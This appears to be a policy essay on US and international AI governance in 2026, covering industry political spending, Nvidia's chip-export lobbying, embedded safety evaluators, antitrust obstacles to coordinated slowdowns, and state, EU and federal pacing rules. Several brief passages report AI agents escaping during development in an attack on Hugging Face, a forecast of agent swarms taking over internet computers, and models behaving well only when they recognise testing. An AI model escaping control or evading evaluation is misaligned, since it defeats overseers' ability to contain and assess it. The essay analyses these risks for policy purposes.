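NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and results, using Public First's own figure for its spending. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action, one of the network's groups, had raised. Meta also started a committee, partly to oppose state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

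Leading the Future's high success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a congressional primary in June. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. Spending alone can't explain the result, since the side with less money won, but other legislators will have noticed that he was targeted and lost.

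The victory also caused problems for the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote sweeping AI laws in California and Colorado.

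Voters have turned against the AI industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. But blocking a law takes much less support than passing one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so even a united party would need four Republican votes. Access to a few dozen senators could therefore be worth more to Leading the Future than its mixed results suggest.

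### Advisers, former officials and company evidence

Both networks hired people who know how Congress works. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Leading the Future hired Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Moving from government to such groups is legal and common, but officials who hope to do the same have a reason to avoid antagonizing potential employers.

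Companies can also gain influence when someone who shares their views advises the president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's special adviser on AI, repeatedly argued for selling more American chips to China. In January 2026 he opposed a bill to restrict those sales, but a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). His advice suited Nvidia, though he may have believed that sales would strengthen American technology.

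Companies probably gain more influence from their control over information. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. But five months earlier, Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, on a list of companies it wouldn't sell to, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Some Megaspeed employees had not wanted Nvidia's staff to examine their systems.

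In December 2026 Huang admitted to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports. He said his earlier statements had been truthful and that he didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Even if he was being honest, officials who relied on his assurance in 2025 would have underestimated the smuggling.

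Nvidia also changed its position on tracking exported chips. It and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. Legislators who couldn't test the original claim might have abandoned a workable rule because of it, though the technology may have improved between the two statements.

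Governments depend on frontier developers because the developers run most of the tests on their own models. Former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

A common argument in Washington against regulating AI is that it would let China overtake the United States. Leading the Future's first television advertisement for a Texas candidate praised his support for technology investment "so we can defeat China" but didn't mention AI, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript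 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The worry is reasonable. It applies the race argument to countries. The country with the best AI may gain better cyberweapons, better military planning and more say in how other countries control AI.

The risk of falling behind China counts against a particular rule only if the rule would slow American developers enough to matter and Chinese developers would not slow down too. Falling behind would also have to be worse than the danger the rule would reduce.

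Whether safety rules would erase the American lead in AI depends partly on the size of that lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading American ones in September. If a safety test delayed each American release by two weeks while work on the next model continued, the lead would fall from four months to three and a half and stay there. If a rule instead made American development 20% slower, the lead would shrink by 2.4 months a year and disappear after 20 months.

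The argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that slows development itself than against one that requires testing or disclosure. It hardly applies to the RAISE Act's requirement to report serious incidents, because reporting takes little time.

Both calculations assume that Chinese developers would maintain their current pace. But if they train their models partly on the outputs of American models, they would slow down too. Four months may also understate the American lead in the most dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that even recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 were far behind on cybersecurity tests.

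It is harder to know how China would respond to American restraint. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI, so not every Chinese developer ignores safety. But this is weak evidence that China would slow down.

The argument for keeping America's AI lead over China also supports measures that some of its supporters don't want. If the lead is so important, the United States should protect its models from Chinese spies and stop China from getting the best chips. OpenAI uses a similar premise to argue for caution. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, the company argues that an advantage in chips would let American developers pace their work and give governments more time to improve oversight.

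Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has argued against regulating AI, warning that restrictions would halt its progress, while also asking to sell chips to China. He reconciles the two positions by claiming that export limits haven't slowed China down, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, but it can still train modern AI models.

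The Commerce Department had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports. In January 2026 it began to judge each application separately, on conditions that Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) describes:

- A company could ship to China and Macau no more than half the number of chips it shipped to American customers.
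- The exports could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they arrived there.

If Nvidia shipped a million of these chips to American customers, it could send another 500,000 to China. By 11 May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

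The tariff gave the government its own financial interest in the sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If the tariff applied to that whole amount, the government would have collected $600 million from exports whose danger it was supposed to judge.

China did not accept every chip available to it. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper products without explanation.

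American officials had concluded that selling older chips to China could slow its efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. China's reluctance to buy them gives this argument some support, because Beijing wanted technology companies to buy Chinese processors and evidently thought that American chips would compete with them. But Beijing reportedly also feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, and that fear would explain its reluctance equally well.

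There is stronger evidence against Huang's claim that the limits don't work. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries, and Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If so, developers are getting around the limits, but they would be unlikely to go to that trouble for chips they didn't need.

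A new US rule requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Previously, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split within the government.

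### Did Nvidia capture the policy?

In 2025 Nvidia helped to get the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. The White House also lobbied against the act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

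Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department then handed the case to the Justice Department, and says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions.

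But the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Officials also had a security argument for allowing the H200, though a weak one.

The House committee's vote of 42 to 2 in January suggests what less dependent officials would have chosen. It came nine months before the scandal that turned much of Washington against Nvidia. In November, Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation that China denies. He resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to. Huang told senators he didn't believe Trump had expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

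Nvidia's lobbying probably won it looser export rules than officials would otherwise have written, though nobody has proved corruption. Its influence also had limits. By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the next defence package, which Congress still had to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment.

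### Developers that want tighter limits

Anthropic publicly supported all three bills. OpenAI was reluctant at first but privately told legislators in November that it favoured tighter controls, Kasanmascheff reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI have good security reasons to support limits on exports of advanced chips to China, because the chips could help a hostile government train a model for cyberattacks. They also have commercial reasons, because the same chips help Chinese developers offer cheaper rivals to Claude and ChatGPT.

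American developers might get more chips too. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the November rule would not affect total revenue because so many customers were waiting. If she is right, other customers will buy all the chips that China can't. The investment bank Jefferies disagrees and expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Microsoft and Amazon had backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have protected their place in the queue for chips.

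### Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

Critics accuse developers of warning about catastrophe for their own benefit. They say the warnings make models sound powerful enough to be worth paying for, and might frighten governments into passing rules that competitors can't afford to follow.

Critics have some reason to be suspicious of the timing, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American officials about Chinese open-weight models in July, when those models were undercutting the two companies' prices. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the call to slow down came at a "very suspicious" time, though she also thinks the companies have real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of the warnings are sincere but fears that governments will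 let the companies form a "safety cartel".

The warnings are a strange choice as advertising. Campaigners now quote Anthropic's statement about uninsurable harm against the company in court. The warnings haven't made the public like AI either. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats won difficult races by campaigning against the industry. Corporate customers may react differently, and the restricted release of Claude Mythos made organisations want it more.

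The accusation that developers support regulation to shut out competitors is more plausible for some rules than for others. The RAISE Act applies only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, which spares most start-ups but could still favour the largest developers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend about 5% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%. But if such laws reliably protected the leaders, OpenAI's president would have had little reason to fund the network that opposed Alex Bores, the act's sponsor. A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also implies that developers can gain from common rules without excluding anyone.

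People outside the companies also take the danger seriously, including many of the AI researchers in the survey that Jones cites. Some of those researchers work in the industry, but thousands of them can't all be trying to promote Claude. Suspicion is more useful when a company recommends a remedy than when it describes a danger, because there are usually several possible remedies and the company will profit more from some than from others.

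### How far to trust an interested adviser

Legislators who can't judge a company's technical proposal for themselves could ask whether it would cost the company more than its rivals, whether the company proposed it before having anything to gain, and whether people without a stake agree with it. The answers don't prove that a proposal is good or bad, but they indicate how much weight to give the company's word.

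The table applies these questions to tighter chip limits and to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI are privately lobbying for such restrictions.

| Question | Tighter limits on chips for China | Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Would it cost the developers more than their rivals? | No, their Chinese rivals would lose chips | No, they would face fewer cheap competitors |
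| Did they propose it before they had an interest? | Doubtful for OpenAI, which came round in 2026 | Probably not |
| Do people without a stake agree? | Mostly | They are divided |

Limits on chip exports to China can benefit US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic commercially, although Anthropic risked annoying Nvidia, one of its shareholders, by supporting them. The US government introduced the controls in October 2022, before the developers took an interest in them and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators from both parties support tighter limits, as do AI safety advocates who don't sell models. Congress therefore has good reasons to consider the limits without relying on what OpenAI or Anthropic says.

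The case for restricting Chinese open-weight models relies more on the developers' own claims. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the dangers of models with their safeguards removed outweigh the benefits to researchers. That concern applies to open-weight models from any country. Von Thun opposes closing the market to Chinese AI.

Companies that make money from open-weight models also have an interest in security policy, and many of them signed an open letter against regulating these models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it too, although OpenAI has reportedly lobbied in private for restrictions on Chinese open models. The White House reportedly prefers banning particular models to a general ban. Before it bans one, government testers could measure what that model can do and whether American open-weight models can already do the same.

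## Rules that bind every competitor

Each AI developer is afraid to slow down alone because it could lose to its competitors. A rule that slows all of them removes most of that fear. Companies can try to agree on limits themselves, or governments can impose them. Either way, the rule has to bind the least careful company, because the others fear losing to it.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

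In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the statement called on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything, but each company's leaders learned that some of their rivals' senior staff also wanted a slowdown.

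Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet, though this is one executive's forecast. He proposed three steps:

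1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

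Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Martin describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. The first step is supposed to provide that assurance.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

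Whether a slowdown favours the leading company depends on how the slowdown works. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If every company develops 20% more slowly, its rivals need five months to reach the point where it is now, so it can charge a premium for longer. A rule could instead stop each company at a set level of capability until it shows that its safeguards work. The leader would reach that level first and have to wait while the others caught up, so it would give up more by supporting this kind of rule.

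### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators make it riskier for a company to break its promises in secret. Rivals that trust the evaluators' reports could also feel less need to hurry.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders need to see more than the finished model. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and many dangers depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave well because it recognises it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports it. The agents escaped during development, so a test of the final model would have come too late.

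Anthropic began to keep its pledge on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR staff have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information that the two sides defined in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

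The team also can't share its work with other METR researchers. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means rivals will learn about Anthropic's progress only from what METR publishes. A report published months later would do little to reassure a competitor worried about a secret sprint.

Altman had promised to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment of misbehaviour covers a single training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind.

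Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

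By December, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge and OpenAI had partly kept its own. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company gives evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

The evaluators may be too few to find much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He would treat the findings as the results of a pilot unless the team grows along with the models' abilities.

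Evaluators may also be too close to the AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That averages about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue each year, so the firm could afford to lose the contract, but the people who work on it may feel less free to risk it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that a co-founder of one of METR's funders, Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

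Even a perfectly independent evaluator can't stop a release under these agreements. If METR reported that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, someone else would have to act on the report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company sets up: technical controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

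The accord relies on reputation. A signatory that pays for an auditor knows that its rivals have promised to do the same, and one that doesn't will look careless to customers and officials. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI.

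The president is unlikely to press for such a limit. He has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in another post, which Mills quotes.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Amodei's second step could be illegal if companies take it by themselves. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly resembles an agreement to produce less, which is one of the things the law is meant to prevent.

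On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the executives' public statements six days earlier were part of an illegal agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Their evidence of an agreement seems weak so far, because executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily promised one another anything.

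A written agreement to be cautious together would be much riskier, since successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. As an invented example, suppose 30 million Americans pay $20 a month, and a year of slower progress makes the service worth 10% less to them. Each subscriber would lose $24, and the companies would owe $72 per person, or about $2.2 billion in total.

Competitors who agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

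Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. They may have had different conversations in mind. Warning a rival about a faulty training method carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

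*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests another way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. The worry is reasonable, but an exemption would be safer if it covered only named subjects, required an official to attend and expired after a year or two.

Legislation avoids most of the problem, because companies can lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying it isn't a conspiracy.

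### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents (usually within 15 days), and let employees report serious dangers without punishment.

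SB 53 weakens a company's incentive to hide bad news. Without the law, a developer that admits to a dangerous fault may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. The law also turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but this gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company can comply with a vague plan that is easy to follow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

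The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law's effect therefore depends on what customers, journalists and courts do with the information.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a similar plan but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reports could help other developers avoid the same fault, although an agency with few technical staff might not understand a report in time to warn anyone.

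Legislators in Illinois considered independent audits in 2026. An audit law requires an outsider to check whether a developer follows its plan, so a company gains less by writing a good plan and ignoring it. Such a law is weaker if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor that the developer can replace has a reason to be lenient.

There is good evidence from pollution control that how auditors are assigned and paid matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random and paid from a common fund, with extra checks on their accuracy. They were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A state could assign AI auditors in the same way, though far fewer people know how to audit a frontier developer than how to measure factory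 pollution.

### The European fine

The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. It covers any general-purpose model that a company offers in the EU, even one built elsewhere. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce any risks that could affect society as a whole, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale before the duties began.

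The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in annual revenue. For larger companies, the maximum is about eleven days' revenue, which at the third-quarter rate is $2.0 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI. The actual maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous year's revenue. If the company's revenue had doubled since then, the maximum would be about five and a half days of its current revenue.

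Suppose the Act required Anthropic to hold back a model for six months, as in the earlier example. By releasing it early, Anthropic would keep $3.4 billion in revenue, or about $2.9 billion in profit at its 85% margin. The table compares that gain with what the Commission could do, and assumes that a fifth of Anthropic's sales are in the EU.

| Consequence of the early release | Expected cost to Anthropic | Is it more than the $2.9bn gain? |
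|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, with a 50% chance of being caught | $1.0bn | No |
| Maximum fine, certain | $2.0bn | No |
| Six months without EU sales, with a 50% chance | $2.9bn | About equal |
| Six months without EU sales, certain | $5.8bn | Yes |

The fine alone would not deter this release. It could deter a company from skipping a delay of up to about four months, because a company certain to receive the maximum fine would lose more than it gained by releasing early. For longer delays, the stronger deterrent is the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or to have it withdrawn or recalled.

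The Commission may hesitate to use that power because European businesses would lose tools they depend on and the American government might retaliate. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market. It barely applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research in California, even though an agent that escaped from there could attack computers in Europe.

### A speed limit in federal law

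No American federal law limits the pace of AI development. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe.
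- Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build an even more advanced one.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period is the most unusual idea. It targets the incentive to let each model build the next as quickly as possible. The table shows how many generations of models a developer could produce in a year if it waited out the full period after finishing each model before starting the next.

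| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 60-day wait would slow a developer by a quarter if each generation took six months to build. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would slow it by 86%. The rule therefore slows companies least now and would slow them most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A developer could weaken the rule by releasing a series of small updates and claiming that none was a new model, or by using an older model to prepare the next generation during the wait.

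Anthropic has adopted a milder version of the wait Amodei suggests for everyone. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the company will wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to make future models more capable, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he suggests. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, while it improves security. It has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

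OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It asks for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argues that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, but it leaves open who would enforce them.

A threshold also needs a reliable measurement. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so a lower number is better. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from teaching a model to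 reason step by step. A company could stay below the threshold while its agents became much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He names xAI and Meta as examples and says Anthropic could game the reports too.

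Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI systems too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove companies' reason to race to build such systems, but officials would need to recognise one before anyone finished building it.

Punto Informatico expects the new Democratic majority in Congress to make an AI law more likely, but the president could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

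### Public development and state ownership

Governments could also set up a public laboratory to build AI. If it sold nothing, it would have no customers to lose and no share price to protect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that private companies would hurry less if a cautious public project were also competing.

Such a project would need an enormous budget to compete seriously. CERN, the European physics laboratory often suggested as a model, spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, while Anthropic's five largest compute deals alone would cost about $103 billion a year at full capacity. A laboratory of CERN's size could do valuable safety research, but the leading companies would have little reason to fear losing to it.

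A government could instead buy part of a developer, as the United States did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A tenth of Anthropic at the listing price would cost about $110 billion. The government could press for caution as a shareholder, but its share of any dividends would give officials a reason to approve profitable releases. A special share with a veto but no dividends would avoid this conflict. The US government obtained such veto rights over U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker.

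A state-run programme would go furthest. It would end commercial racing within the country, and spy agencies could help protect the models from theft. A government also can't avoid the consequences of harm to its own citizens the way shareholders can.

But governments often ignore harm to foreigners. The release described earlier would earn a company $20 billion and cause $50 billion of expected harm worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the harm fell evenly, their share would be about $2 billion. An American government that owned the company and cared only about Americans would still release the model.

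States also race each other. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944, when he learned Germany had given up, but almost everyone else carried on, even after Germany surrendered. A secret state programme would also have fewer outside critics than a listed company and would be harder for citizens to sue. State ownership would therefore help most if the main danger came from competition between companies in the same country, and least if it came from competition with China.

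### Developers that the rules don't reach

A national rule can shift dangerous work to companies it doesn't cover. Climate economists call this leakage, as when a carbon tax drives a steel mill abroad. Suppose a rule removes ten units of danger from American developers, but some of their customers switch to foreign developers, whose added work creates three units. Leakage is then 30%, and the rule still removes seven units overall. The rule makes the world more dangerous only if leakage exceeds 100%.

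Leakage could even be negative, because slower progress in America would also slow any foreign developers that learn from American models' answers.

To slow trailing competitors, Amodei supports limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised training on American models' answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would also protect Anthropic's sales, but slowing AI development in the United States is much riskier without them.

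Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so a rule has to prevent publication, and it works only if the developer obeys it. The EU exempts many open-weight models from some of its requirements, but not the most powerful ones. But a developer with no business in Europe could still publish a model online and ignore a fine.

### Limits between countries

An international limit could reach these developers and reduce each government's fear of falling behind. Such a limit barely exists so far. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reports across countries. These measures would help governments warn one another, but they wouldn't slow anyone down.

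China also has reason to distrust an American plan. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps the best chips from it. The state newspaper China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware. The United States could still help bring about an agreement by offering to relax the chip controls in return for inspections, but the extra chips would make any cheating more dangerous.

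The hardest part of enforcing such rules is verifying compliance. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme to make them after joining in the 1970s. Inspectors have had more success checking compliance with nuclear weapons agreements, partly because they can count missiles and measure uranium.

AI falls between the two. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a city. Governments could count the chips as they left the factory, require owners to declare where the chips were, and send inspectors to check. They would find it harder to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or serving customers.

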